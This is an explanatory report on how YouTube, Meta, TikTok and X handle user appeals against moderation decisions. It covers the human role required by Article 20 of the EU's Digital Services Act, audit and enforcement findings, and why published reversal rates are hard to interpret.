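# Appeals inside platforms: how YouTube, Meta, TikTok and X reconsider moderation decisions, and how far humans take part

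## How an appeal inside a platform works

An internal appeal is a request that an online platform reconsider one of its own moderation decisions, such as deleting a post, restricting a video or disabling an account. Users contested roughly 165 million decisions this way over two years, and platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, according to European Commission figures cited in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026). The Commission compiled the figures under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law that requires online platforms to accept these appeals and calls them internal complaints.

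Software makes many of the first moderation decisions. An appeal may then go to a person, who reads the post and reconsiders the decision, or to another automated check much like the first. Users see only the outcome, so it is hard for them to tell which kind of review they got.

### From upload to removal

A new post can come to a platform's attention in several ways. A machine-learning model called a classifier scores how likely the post is to break a rule. Software compares the post with a matching bank, which holds digital fingerprints of content the platform has already judged. Other users can report it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also catches bots by limiting how fast an account can act, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

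The next step depends largely on how confident the software is. YouTube says that its systems decide alone only when they are highly confident, and that in most cases they send the video to a trained reviewer before YouTube acts on it. On Facebook, software makes most removals without waiting for a person. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million pieces of unpaid content in the EU, 19.3 million of them by automated means.

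The Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, reviews selected Meta decisions after the company's own appeals have run out. Its *Wampum belt* decision records one post's path in unusual detail. In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a belt woven from shells to commemorate the children of a former residential school in Kamloops, British Columbia, where a First Nation had announced the discovery of unmarked graves. The title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quoted an old slogan of forced assimilation. No user reported the post, but the next day one classifier marked it as possible hate speech, without much confidence, and another predicted that many people would see it. Because of the likely audience, Meta's system sent the post to a human reviewer, who judged it hate speech and removed it.

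A person therefore took part before the removal. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of research on automated moderation, distinguishes this from systems where software acts alone and a person gets involved only if the user asks. The artist's appeal also went to a human.

### The appeal and the second decision

After removing a post, the platform notifies the user. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), explains that the notice often contains a link to the appeal form. The link identifies the post and the violation, so the user may need only one click. Some platforms deliberately add steps, such as asking the user to read the rule first. Extra steps reduce the number of weak appeals, but they also put off people who doubt that anyone will listen.

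A text box lets users supply context that the first decision missed, but their explanations take time to read and can contain false claims or threats against staff.

The appeal then joins a queue. Triage, the rules that order the queue, matters a lot when reviewers are scarce. In one Oversight Board case, a post that Meta had wrongly removed waited for further review because few Urdu-speaking reviewers were available and Meta's software had given other posts higher priority scores.

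A reviewer needs the content and the rule, but platforms differ in whether they also show the first decision, the account's history and the user's explanation. In 2021 Meta did not tell its appeal reviewers that a case was an appeal or what the first decision had been, because it believed that knowing would bias them. The artist's appeal went to a second reviewer, also based in the Asia-Pacific region, who made the same mistake as the first. Meta could not tell the Oversight Board why, because its moderators do not record reasons for individual decisions. The board asked Meta to test whether reviewers do better when they know that a case is an appeal. It had already recommended letting users point to an exception in the rules. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* reports that the company added a feature for explanations in 2023, first on Facebook and then on Instagram.

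Platforms have a reasonable case for hiding the first decision from the appeal reviewer, who might otherwise simply defer to it. TSPA also warns that if moderators and appeal reviewers apply different standards, a post can be removed, restored and removed again. But when the second review is done the same way as the first, it tends to repeat the same mistakes. In the wampum belt case, the second human reviewer did not correct the first one's error. One case cannot establish how often that happens, but it shows that a person can review an appeal without really reconsidering the decision.

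Meta's *Appealed content*, as of November 2022, describes a procedure in which the post stays hidden during the appeal. If the second reviewer agrees with the removal, the appeal ends and the post stays down. If the second reviewer disagrees, a third decides, so the post is restored only if both disagree with the removal.

A successful appeal should also undo the penalties that came with the removal. In the Urdu-language case, Meta lifted a restriction on the user's account and reversed the strikes, which count towards heavier penalties. The artist's internal appeal did not get the post of the belt restored. Meta restored it on 27 August, after the Oversight Board had picked the case, and told the artist on 30 September.

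A platform may reverse a decision that was right when it was made, because the rules have since changed. TSPA notes that a platform can judge an old post under the new rule when its author appeals, so reviewers don't need training on earlier versions of the rules.

### Who appeals, and about what

The artist's request was an author appeal, which comes from the person whose post the platform restricted. A reporter appeal comes from someone who reported content and learned that it would stay up. Wrongly rejecting an author appeal keeps legitimate speech off the platform, while wrongly rejecting a reporter appeal leaves harmful material up. Both kinds are common. In the EU in the first half of 2025, Meta counted 1.94 million reporter appeals about ordinary Facebook content and 2.25 million author appeals over removed content.

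Appeals about disabled accounts can be harder to review than appeals about removed posts. A reviewer can look at a removed post, but a platform may disable an account for a single grave violation, a run of smaller ones, or a pattern in which no individual post breaks any rule, such as how fast the account acts or its links to accounts the platform has already banned. In the last case, a reviewer learns very little from finding harmless posts on the profile. To reconsider the decision properly, the reviewer would need to see the signals behind it and know how reliable those signals are.

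Users can also appeal the loss of an account. Facebook terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU in those six months, about 97 percent of them by automated means, and received 3.8 million appeals against terminations. Meta files most of the terminations under "account integrity". Users cannot access any Facebook service while their appeal is pending. The Oversight Board began taking appeals about posts in 2020 but did not take up Meta's approach to disabling accounts until the second half of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

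### Four ways an appeal can end

In case-by-case human review, a person examines and decides each appeal. YouTube says that it does this whenever a user appeals a content decision. This method takes the most labour, and it requires people to look at material that may be graphic or distressing. The argument for it is that appeals are meant to catch every other error in the system. TSPA adds that most people who appeal sincerely believe they did nothing wrong, so appealed decisions should include a higher share of real mistakes than moderation decisions overall. There are also fewer of them, which leaves less data for training software to review appeals.

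Under supervised automation, software decides individual appeals while qualified staff oversee the system. The platform gets quick decisions at low cost, and fewer people have to look at disturbing images. Meta describes similar oversight of its automated moderation: it audits random samples of decisions, tracks how often appeals succeed, and may send engineers to investigate when the numbers look abnormal. Such checks can catch a classifier that is failing on thousands of posts, but they help much less when a user appeals over one unusual post, because that post will probably never be sampled.

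According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), platforms often use automation in appeals only to order the queue, decide the cases that matter least to users, and reject appeals from people who have abused the process. The obvious reason for these rejections is spam, since somebody with thousands of fake accounts could easily appeal for each of them. It is unclear how common such appeals are. TSPA thinks that deliberate bad actors seldom appeal, but Meyer and Pershan (2022), writing for EU DisinfoLab, a group that investigates disinformation, describe one person who appealed the removal of a whole network of accounts and got them back. In the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits platforms from deciding appeals solely by automated means.

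Some appeals end without a review of the merits. The platform may close an appeal because it arrived too late, because staff have already corrected the decision, or because a heavier penalty on the same account makes the appeal pointless. Users also withdraw appeals. Platforms may also lack the capacity to review every appeal, and in 2022 Meta warned that it might not review everything in busy periods. Meta offered no appeal at all over child exploitation imagery. The EU's standard reporting templates, in force since July 2025, classify appeals that led to no decision as "omitted" (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*).

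Real systems combine these endings. Software may dismiss late appeals, decide the easy ones and send the rest to people. The labels platforms publish may not reliably show how software and people divide the work. Trujillo and colleagues found signs that platforms interpret "solely", "partially" and "non-automated" moderation differently, even when they fill in the same template.

### Waiting time and handling time

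Platforms publish how long users wait for an answer. They could also publish handling time, the time a reviewer spends working on the case, which would be more useful for judging the quality of a review. An appeal might sit in a queue for 50 minutes before a reviewer glances at it for 20 seconds, and only those 20 seconds are handling time. The waiting time is therefore only an upper limit on how long any one reviewer spent on the case.

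For Facebook and Instagram together, Meta reported a median wait of 0.9 hours for a decision on an appeal in the first half of 2025, whether the appeal came from the person who posted the content or the person who reported it. In the same report, Meta gave a median of 9.2 hours for acting on legal notices alleging that Facebook content was illegal, and said that people review all of those notices except duplicates. One would expect a tenfold gap if software settled many of the appeals.

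It is not proof, though. Staff check a legal notice against Facebook's own rules and then, if the content passes, against the law, which takes longer than rechecking a post under one rule. A company can also assign enough reviewers to appeals to keep the queue short. A mix of many instant automated answers and fewer slow human ones can produce the same 54-minute median as consistently brief human reviews. A long wait is also weak evidence of careful human review, since an appeal may spend days in a queue before software closes it.

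### How appeals spread, 2018 to 2022

Facebook had long let people appeal when it removed a profile, a Page or a Group. In April 2018 it extended the right to individual posts, beginning with removals for nudity or sexual activity, hate speech and graphic violence. In *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, Bickert (2018) promised a second review "always by a person", typically within 24 hours. Facebook then had about 7,500 content reviewers. Bickert also said the company was working on appeals for people who report content.

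In October 2020, Johnson (2020) announced in *A Privacy-Protected Way to Refer Cases to the Oversight Board* that users who had exhausted Facebook's own process could appeal a removal to the new Oversight Board. From April 2021, they could also ask the board to consider content that the company had left up, according to Rosen (2021) in *Users Can Now Appeal Content Left Up on Facebook or Instagram*. The board could not handle appeals in bulk, and by June 2022 its list had 29 cases.

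The COVID-19 pandemic led platforms to rely more on automated moderation. Google, which owns YouTube, acknowledged that its systems were probably removing too much content, and Facebook gave users fewer chances to appeal.

In June 2022, Meyer and Pershan compared the public rules and help pages of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter. All four platforms offered some form of appeal, but the terms and scope differed. Users who reported other people's content had the weakest options. Meta had announced only that January that Facebook was starting to accept appeals over reported content it had left up, and Meyer and Pershan found no such option on YouTube or Twitter. Twitter told reporters the outcome only if it had acted, and YouTube's support pages did not explain whether reporters would hear anything. Users whose own posts were moderated had better options, though YouTube allowed them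 only one appeal per strike. Because the comparison relies on what the companies published, it shows which kinds of appeal existed in 2022 but not who decided them. By then, EU lawmakers had agreed the text of the DSA, which gave reporters a right of appeal and legally required platforms to involve qualified staff.

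## What EU law requires of humans in deciding appeals

Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide appeals under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Lawyers disagree about whether this means that a person must examine every appeal or that qualified staff need only oversee the system. Platforms may legally let software settle an appeal only under the second reading.

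### What Article 20 covers

Under Article 20, reproduced in full in Prighter's *Article 20 Internal complaint-handling system*, users can contest a decision to remove a post, block access to it or make it less visible. They can also contest the suspension or termination of an account, and restrictions on earning money from what they publish. People who report content can contest a decision to leave it up. Everyone has at least six months to complain from the day the platform told them of its decision, and the platform cannot charge for it.

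The system must be easy to use and help users submit complaints that are precise and "adequately substantiated". Platforms must handle complaints in a timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary way, though the article sets no deadline in days. A platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it enough reason to conclude that the content broke neither the law nor the platform's rules, that the user's conduct did not warrant the penalty, or that it was wrong to dismiss a report. It must always give the user a reasoned decision and information about other remedies, such as bodies that settle disputes out of court.

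The DSA lets platforms use software alone to make the original moderation decision. Article 20(6) requires human involvement only once somebody complains. The article does not define supervision, list the qualifications staff need or specify how much of a decision software may make. Recital 58, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes complaint systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used". Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves.

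### The argument for reviewing the system

The most developed argument against a human check on every complaint comes from Griffin and Stallman (2024), in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement*, published on the legal site Verfassungsblog. They first argue from the text that the word "supervision" seems to leave room for a more senior role than checking appeals one at a time, since someone can supervise work without redoing each piece of it. They also point out that recital 58 makes the "systems", rather than the complaints, subject to human review.

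They are right about the grammar of the recital, but "where automated means are used" could also mean that a person has to step in wherever software is used. And the binding paragraph is about decisions and does not mention systems.

Griffin and Stallman then ask what human review is for, using a list of possible purposes from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price. Reviewers might correct a system's errors, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, take responsibility for mistakes, help users deal with the system, or simply keep their jobs. Griffin and Stallman reject the last purpose because moderation is badly paid and distressing work. They think other parts of the DSA already deal with responsibility, and they see little dignity in a post getting a quick look from an overworked stranger. The remaining purposes are correcting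 errors, giving reasons and making decisions understandable to users.

They argue that reviewing every complaint would serve these purposes badly. They note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in one three-month period. Moderators work to quotas and follow rigid procedures, and people tend to defer to software (automation bias). Giving moderators more cases would therefore produce more rubber-stamping.

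The YouTube figures overstate the problem because they count removals, and users appeal only a fraction of those. Griffin and Stallman quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who thinks even the appeals would overload any practical workforce, but that depends on how long each appeal takes and how many reviewers a company will pay for. Automation bias also depends partly on how the review is designed. Reviewers cannot defer to a decision they have not seen, and in 2021 Meta was already hiding the first decision from its appeal reviewers.

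Instead, Griffin and Stallman want a smaller, better-trained and better-paid workforce. Policy experts would review statistically representative samples of decisions and give detailed feedback. The software would have to show them what triggered each decision. If it had misclassified news reporting about terrorism as terrorist recruitment, an expert could identify the features that distinguish the two, and engineers could use them to improve the system. If a matching tool kept removing lawful copies of a file, staff would look for the flaw in how entries get into its reference database. Fixing that flaw should correct more cases than restoring the copies one by one. Platforms could also move experts to the most urgent problems, such as political misinformation before a close election.

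Having experts review samples of rejected appeals would probably find recurring errors faster than thousands of hurried individual reviews, but it is harder to reconcile with the wording of paragraph 6. If an expert reviews a sample a month after software rejected the appeals in it, it is hard to argue that the platform took those decisions under the expert's supervision. Users whose appeals fell outside the sample would gain nothing unless the platform also reopened similar cases.

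Griffin and Stallman make an exception for people who lose all access to a platform. They think these users should generally be able to appeal to a human representative and have a real exchange with that person, because a banned user can lose income, reputation and contacts. If a classifier caused a wrongful ban, they think staff should also review and relabel the training examples behind the error.

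The exception is sensible, but paragraph 6 does not distinguish between a banned account and a hidden comment. The best legal basis for the exception may be the separate duty to handle complaints diligently, which could require more care when the penalty is heavier. Griffin and Stallman would also allow narrow exclusions for cases such as spam and duplicate accounts. On Facebook those exclusions might not stay narrow, because Meta files most of its account terminations under "account integrity". Someone whom software had wrongly identified as a spammer would then lose the right to a human review because of the mistake they wanted to contest.

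### The argument for a person on every complaint

Paragraph 6 applies to "the decisions, referred to in paragraph 5", and paragraph 5 covers the platform's reasoned decision on the content at issue in a particular complaint. Each complaint leads to its own decision, so the requirement for human involvement seems to apply to each decision. Griffin and Stallman omit the cross-reference when they quote paragraph 6, though it is the strongest textual evidence against their reading.

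The paragraph also contains two conditions, joined by "and". If a qualified supervisor in the background were enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated, the second condition would add nothing to the first. It is also not enough that people wrote the software and labelled its training data, because that is true of all moderation software, and no decision could then ever be solely automated.

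Still, the "not solely" requirement is easy to meet. A moderator might approve software's recommendations in batches, or spend two seconds on each, and the platform could argue that a person had contributed to every decision. EU lawmakers had used clearer language in Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, which provides that decisions to block or remove uploads "shall be subject to human review". They put a similar phrase in recital 58 of the DSA but chose the looser "supervision" for the binding text, which supports Griffin and Stallman's view.

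Article 20 requires a platform to give a reasoned decision on a complaint, but it does not require a person to write the reasons. The platform must assess whether the complaint contains sufficient grounds for reversal. It can hardly do this by running the same classifier on the same post, because that would leave out what the user wrote in the complaint. However, other software can read the complaint and write a reply, so the duty to give a reasoned decision does not by itself require human involvement.

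Enarsson (2025) notes in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised* that people are better than software at recognising irony, intent, idiom and cultural nuance, which is a practical reason to involve them in moderation. She cites research on automated systems that misread the language of drag queens and removed their posts. In her account, the DSA shifts some responsibility to users, who have to take steps such as requesting human review of an automated decision. This assumes that users who ask for human review get it.

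Enarsson also finds that EU rules rarely state outright that human judgement of context is necessary, so her findings give limited support to a strict reading of paragraph 6. Even a reviewer able to understand the context may miss it, as both reviewers did in the wampum belt case.

On balance, the wording favours requiring some human involvement in each decision, because the cross-reference to individual decisions is in the binding text, while Griffin and Stallman's best evidence is in a recital. But that involvement could be small, and paragraph 6 does not clearly require anyone to reconsider the case afresh, so users might gain very little even if a person takes part in every appeal.

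### Similar rules elsewhere

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, uses a similar phrase. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A working party of European data protection authorities interpreted "based solely" to mean that no human takes part in the decision process. In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an automated score can itself count as a decision if it plays a determining role in what happens to the person.

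If courts applied the same approach to Article 20, platforms could not satisfy paragraph 6 by having staff approve whatever the software recommended. Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards would seem even less adequate, because no human would have taken part in most of the decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions with serious effects, whereas the DSA lets users complain about a single hidden comment. The GDPR also permits fully automated decisions in some cases, such as when EU law authorises them and provides safeguards. For automated decisions based on a contract or consent, it gives people an explicit right to human intervention, which is more direct than anything in Article 20 of the DSA.

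Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires less than EU law. Section 21 requires social media services to run a complaints procedure that is easy to use and leads to "appropriate action", but it does not require a human reviewer. The procedure covers users who lose a post or an account because the service judged their content illegal.

### What auditors have found

The DSA requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 21 platforms and two search engines. No platform failed on paragraph 6. About 90 percent of the opinions were positive, and the rest were positive with comments.

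KPMG reports these results for all the platforms together, but it also notes that X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation, so its auditor cannot have failed it on paragraph 6. The auditor still gave X a negative opinion overall because of the number of open Commission investigations. For the same reason, the auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram.

Platforms did worse on the duty to inform users of the outcome. The share of auditors' opinions on paragraph 5 that were negative rose from 15 percent to 24 percent in a year. Across Article 20, most of the auditors' objections were about timing. Platforms handled complaints late, took too long to tell users the result, or restricted access to the disputed content or account data too early.

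The good results on paragraph 6 do not prove that people are examining the appeals. An auditor has to interpret the paragraph before testing compliance with it, and one who accepted Griffin and Stallman's interpretation could pass a platform where software decided most cases. KPMG found that auditors disclosed their methods inconsistently and that the methods varied between obligations. Some tests covered a company's internal controls, and others covered what it had done. An auditor could confirm that a company had a supervision policy and trained staff without examining any appeals.

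A more useful audit would follow a random sample of appeals from the user's complaint to the final decision. It would record whether a person opened the case, what they could see, how long they spent on it and whether they were allowed to overrule the software.

### What regulators have enforced

In 2025, Enarsson described case law on the EU's moderation rules as limited and noted that the Court of Justice had not given clear direction. Regulators have been more active, though mostly on other parts of Article 20.

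The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025 it provisionally concluded that Facebook and Instagram did not allow users to challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to EUbusiness, the Commission objected that users did not appear able to explain their appeals or supply evidence. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had passed dozens of user complaints to the investigation. The Irish regulator has also opened its own proceedings over X's handling of complaints.

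Meta denied breaking the law, saying it had changed its appeal tools since the DSA took effect and was confident that they complied. The Commission's finding is hard to reconcile with the feature Meta introduced in 2023 for users to explain themselves. Perhaps the feature did not cover every kind of appeal, or gave users too little room for their explanations.

On 30 November 2026, the European Commission accepted commitments from Meta and made them legally binding, so it never had to prove its case (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. Users who appeal will get a text box for their explanation and will be able to attach up to three files, according to the Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

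These changes help meet the duty to let users substantiate their complaints. But the published commitments on appeals cover what users can submit, not who reads it. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play (quoted in Stroebele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*).

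Dimitratou's group documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them from EU countries, and says account holders mostly failed to get redress under the DSA. People tend to contact such a group after an appeal has gone wrong, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often appeals fail, but they suggest that a text box will not help everyone. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Fran Ñurinda, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, describes following Meta's link to contest a ban and being told his documents were under review, although he had not submitted any.

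The Commission told Stroebele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings. In early December 2026, it had none open on Meta's content moderation or complaint routes. At national level, РБК-Україна's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень*, a Ukrainian news report, says the German regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025 and started 26 proceedings. The most common complaint was that a platform had restricted an account or service without proper justification, which is a different problem from having no human reviewer.

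Meta's statements leave the human role in appeals unclear. The German newspaper taz reports in *Zensur auf Meta-Plattformen* that Meta says it checks appeals automatically. РБК-Україна, citing The New York Times, reports that Meta promised in March 2026 that people would keep the final say on appeals. Both could be true if software examines each appeal first and a person then confirms or changes the result. If people see only the difficult cases, whether Meta handles the rest lawfully depends on the meaning of paragraph 6, which is unsettled.

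## What the published appeal figures show, and how to read them

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports 165 million appealed decisions, 30 percent of them reversed. The figures don't separate appeals decided by people from those decided by software. They also can't be used to work out how often platforms get their first decisions wrong, because users appeal only some decisions and platforms may judge those appeals badly.

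The Commission adds that 99 percent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, and the rest concerned content reported as illegal. So most appeals are presumably about whether a company applied its own rules correctly. Two companies with different rules could treat the same post differently and both be applying their rules correctly, which limits what we can learn by comparing their reversal rates.

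### Appeals in the second half of 2025

Platforms published their first reports in the EU's common format in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the appeal figures from the largest services. The table gives his numbers for some of them, with Facebook and Instagram added together.

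| Service | Appeals, July–December 2025 | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | about 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| All services that disclosed outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% |

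Maynard's comparison ends in December 2025, and most of these platforms have since published reports for the first half of 2026. The comparison also omits how long decisions took, although the DSA requires platforms to publish the median time. Meta reported a median of 0.9 hours for the previous half-year.

Maynard compiled these figures from the companies' own reports, so they may contain his mistakes as well as theirs. The services he lists individually account for about 41 million of the 45.3 million appeals, and he does not itemise the rest. Companies also correct their reports after publication. For example, Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced a version that was a month old.

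The overall rate of 39.1 percent depends heavily on which services it includes. Maynard had to leave out 17.8 million appeals to Google Search because Google didn't report their outcomes. Including them would bring the overall rate to 28 percent if Google rejected them all, or 56 percent if it granted them all. Google Shopping, SHEIN and Amazon received 7 percent of the appeals with known outcomes but made 16 percent of the reversals. Without these three services, the overall rate would be about 35 percent.

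The Commission's 30 percent and Maynard's 39 percent cover different periods and probably different sets of services, and the Commission does not explain how it treated appeals with no published outcome. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that platforms have become more willing to admit mistakes.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

A single company can have very different reversal rates for different kinds of appeal. In the first half of 2025, Meta acted on 0.3 percent of appeals from people who had reported advertising and other business content on Facebook. People who had lost part of a service on Facebook or Instagram, such as an advertising account, won 62 percent of their appeals. An overall rate for Meta would mostly reflect how many appeals of each kind it received.

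A combined success rate for author and reporter appeals also depends on how many of each there are. For ordinary Facebook content, about 35 percent of author appeals over removals succeeded, against 10 percent of reporter appeals, for a combined rate of 23 percent. If more reporters had appealed, the combined rate would have dropped even with no change in how Meta treated either group.

YouTube's figure is especially hard to interpret because Google reports ads separately from other content, and Maynard adds the two together. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported taking 48 million actions against ads on its own initiative in that half-year, compared with 30 million against user content. The 9.6 percent may therefore be a poor measure of how appeals from people who upload videos turn out. Suppose, for illustration, that four-fifths of the appeals came from advertisers and YouTube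 reversed 6 percent of those. It could have reversed 24 percent of the other appeals, and the overall rate would still be 9.6 percent.

Online shops have the highest rates in the table. Maynard thinks this is because the shops review disputed removals again and restore the products. Another possibility is that sellers fix the problem before they appeal, for example by adding a missing safety document. The shop would then record a reversal even though its first decision was right.

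Companies also differ in what they count as a decided appeal. A company that classes weak or late appeals as "omitted" will have a higher reversal rate than one that rejects them. Automattic's *Report Appeals* includes an extreme case from Tumblr. Of 161 reporter appeals in the first half of 2025, Tumblr rejected two, approved none and classed 159 as invalid. If Tumblr had approved those two, its reversal rate would have been 100 percent of decided appeals and 1 percent of all appeals received.

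Partial reversals are also hard to classify. A platform might shorten a suspension without lifting it, or restore a video but keep it from earning money. Of the eight social media platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Pinterest reported any partial reversals, and they made up 0.5 percent of its outcomes. The other seven probably made some too, but recorded them as full reversals or as rejections.

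The figures also depend on when appeals are decided. If Facebook removes a post in December, the user may appeal in January and get it back in July, so the removal, appeal and restoration would fall into three different reports. Meta warns that its count of restorations can include appeals from earlier periods and may exceed the number of appeals in the current one. Clearing a backlog in July will therefore raise the restoration rate for the second half of the year, regardless of the quality of the decisions.

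When a company changes what it reports, its figures can become hard to compare over time. TikTok included removed comments for the first time in its figures for the second half of 2025, according to *TikTok*, a trade-press article from Global Dating Insights. Any rise in removals or appeals since the previous report could be partly due to that change.

Trujillo and colleagues are much less confident than the European Commission, which says the new template makes it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms take. They compared the platforms' reports with the Commission's database, to which platforms must submit a record of each decision, and found large differences. TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative under its terms but submitted records of only 169 million. Its 15.4 million appeals equal 6 percent of the first number and 9 percent of the second,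 so the share of decisions that users contest is also uncertain.

### Facebook's terminated accounts

Between January and June 2025, Facebook terminated 108,743,431 accounts in the EU. It received 3,802,328 appeals against terminations, equal to 3.5 percent of the accounts terminated. It restored 861,537 accounts, equal to 22.7 percent of the appeals and 0.8 percent of the terminations. Neither of these last two percentages is the share of accounts that Facebook wrongly terminated, although Meta could quote the lower one as evidence of accuracy and a critic could quote the higher one as evidence of carelessness.

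Treating 0.8 percent as the error rate assumes that every termination without a successful appeal was correct. About 105 million terminations were never appealed. If Facebook was wrong about 1 percent of those, it made over a million further mistakes, more than it corrected. People who have wrongly lost an account may miss the notice, give up, or open a new account. Facebook also rejected about 2.9 million appeals, some of which may have been justified.

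The 22.7 percent has the opposite problem, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those who lose an account. If the rate applied to all terminations, Facebook would have wrongly terminated 24.6 million EU accounts in six months. Facebook has about 262 million monthly users in the EU, so almost one in ten would have had to lose an account by mistake, which would probably have been noticed.

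Fake accounts probably explain much of the gap between the two rates, if TSPA is right that deliberate bad actors seldom appeal. Meta does not publish the share of terminated EU accounts that were fake, but its breakdown by reason strongly suggests that the share is large.

| Reason for termination | Terminations | Appeals, as share of terminations | Restored, as share of appeals | Restored, as share of terminations |
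|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account integrity | 106.3 million | 2.7% | 19.6% | 0.5% |
| Fraud and deception | 0.3 million | 37.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| All other reasons | 2.1 million | 40.2% | 31.0% | 12.5% |
| All terminations | 108.7 million | 3.5% | 22.7% | 0.8% |

Facebook classed 98 percent of account terminations as "account integrity", and hardly any of those users appealed. Users appealed about 40 percent of the rest, and Facebook restored roughly one account in eight. The overall rate of 0.8 percent is therefore not useful to someone who lost an account over what they had posted.

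Almost two-thirds of the restored accounts (556,764) came from account integrity, which looks like the most accurate category by far. Because the category involved 106 million accounts, even a tiny error rate affected many people.

The missing figure for fake accounts greatly affects the result. If 95 percent of the terminated accounts were fake and Facebook restored none of those, it restored 16 percent of the accounts that belonged to real people. If 99 percent were fake, it restored 79 percent of them. Neither percentage would be an error rate, since real people can deserve to lose an account.

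The number of fake accounts also changes quickly. Meta (2026) says it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. If terminations in the EU grew at the same rate while Facebook restored the same number of accounts, the share restored would fall by more than a third. Facebook would then appear more accurate even if it wrongly removed as many people as before.

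Some restorations don't correct a mistake. Facebook might rightly disable an account that a hacker is using to send spam, then rightly restore it once the owner has regained control, and the restoration would count as a successful appeal. Because of such cases and the carry-over between reports, the number of wrongful terminations in those six months could even be lower than 861,537.

### What a high or low rate can mean

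Three things determine a reversal rate. Let *q* be the share of appealed decisions that were wrong, *c* the share of those wrong decisions that the review corrects, and *g* the share of correct decisions that the review reverses anyway. The reversal rate is then

R = qc + (1 − q)g.

Platforms publish R and none of the other three. Imagine three platforms that each receive 1,000 appeals and reverse 225 decisions, close to Facebook's rate for accounts:

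- Platform A was wrong in 250 cases, and its reviewers correct 225 of them. They miss 25.
- Platform B was wrong in 750 cases, but its reviewers are rushed and also correct only 225. They leave 525 people with penalties they did not deserve.
- Platform C was wrong in 100 cases. Its reviewers correct them all and let off another 125 people who had broken the rules.

All three platforms would publish a rate of 22.5 percent, so readers couldn't tell from that figure that users of platform B have by far the most to complain about.

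A high reversal rate can therefore come from careless first decisions or from a lenient review. A company might restore borderline posts because arguing over them takes more effort than leaving them up. TikTok's 46.2 percent fits either explanation, and it would also fit a company that removes posts aggressively and relies on appeals to correct the mistakes. A high rate does show that the second decision often differs from the first, but either a person or different software could be making it.

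A low reversal rate can come from accurate first decisions, reviewers who uphold almost every decision they see, or a large number of appeals without merit. The DSA lets platforms warn and then temporarily ignore people who frequently file "manifestly unfounded" appeals. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions of this kind in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. If each of YouTube's suspensions involved a different user who had filed just two appeals in that period, those users would account for about 3 million of YouTube's 7 million appeals.

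That would explain much of YouTube's 9.6 percent, even if its reviews were sound. But YouTube itself decides which appeals are manifestly unfounded. If a company's reviewers reject good appeals too readily, it could also suspend more of the people who file them, so the suspensions are not independent evidence that the appeals were bad.

Platforms also publish accuracy figures, but a high figure doesn't mean that their software catches most violations. TikTok (2025) claimed 99.2 percent accuracy for the first half of 2025, though not for appeals. Accuracy usually means the share of all judgments that were right, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone. Since most posts are harmless, software can score very well while missing nearly all violations. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined, YouTube gave its automated moderation of user content an accuracy of 98.9 percent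 but a recall of 0.15 percent, which means that the software found only 0.15 percent of actual violations.

Precision, the share of items flagged by the software that really break the rules, is more useful here. YouTube reported 86 percent precision for user content, which means about 14 percent of the flagged items did not break the rules. If people whose content was wrongly flagged are more likely to appeal, more than 14 percent of appeals should succeed, but YouTube reversed its decision in only 9.6 percent.

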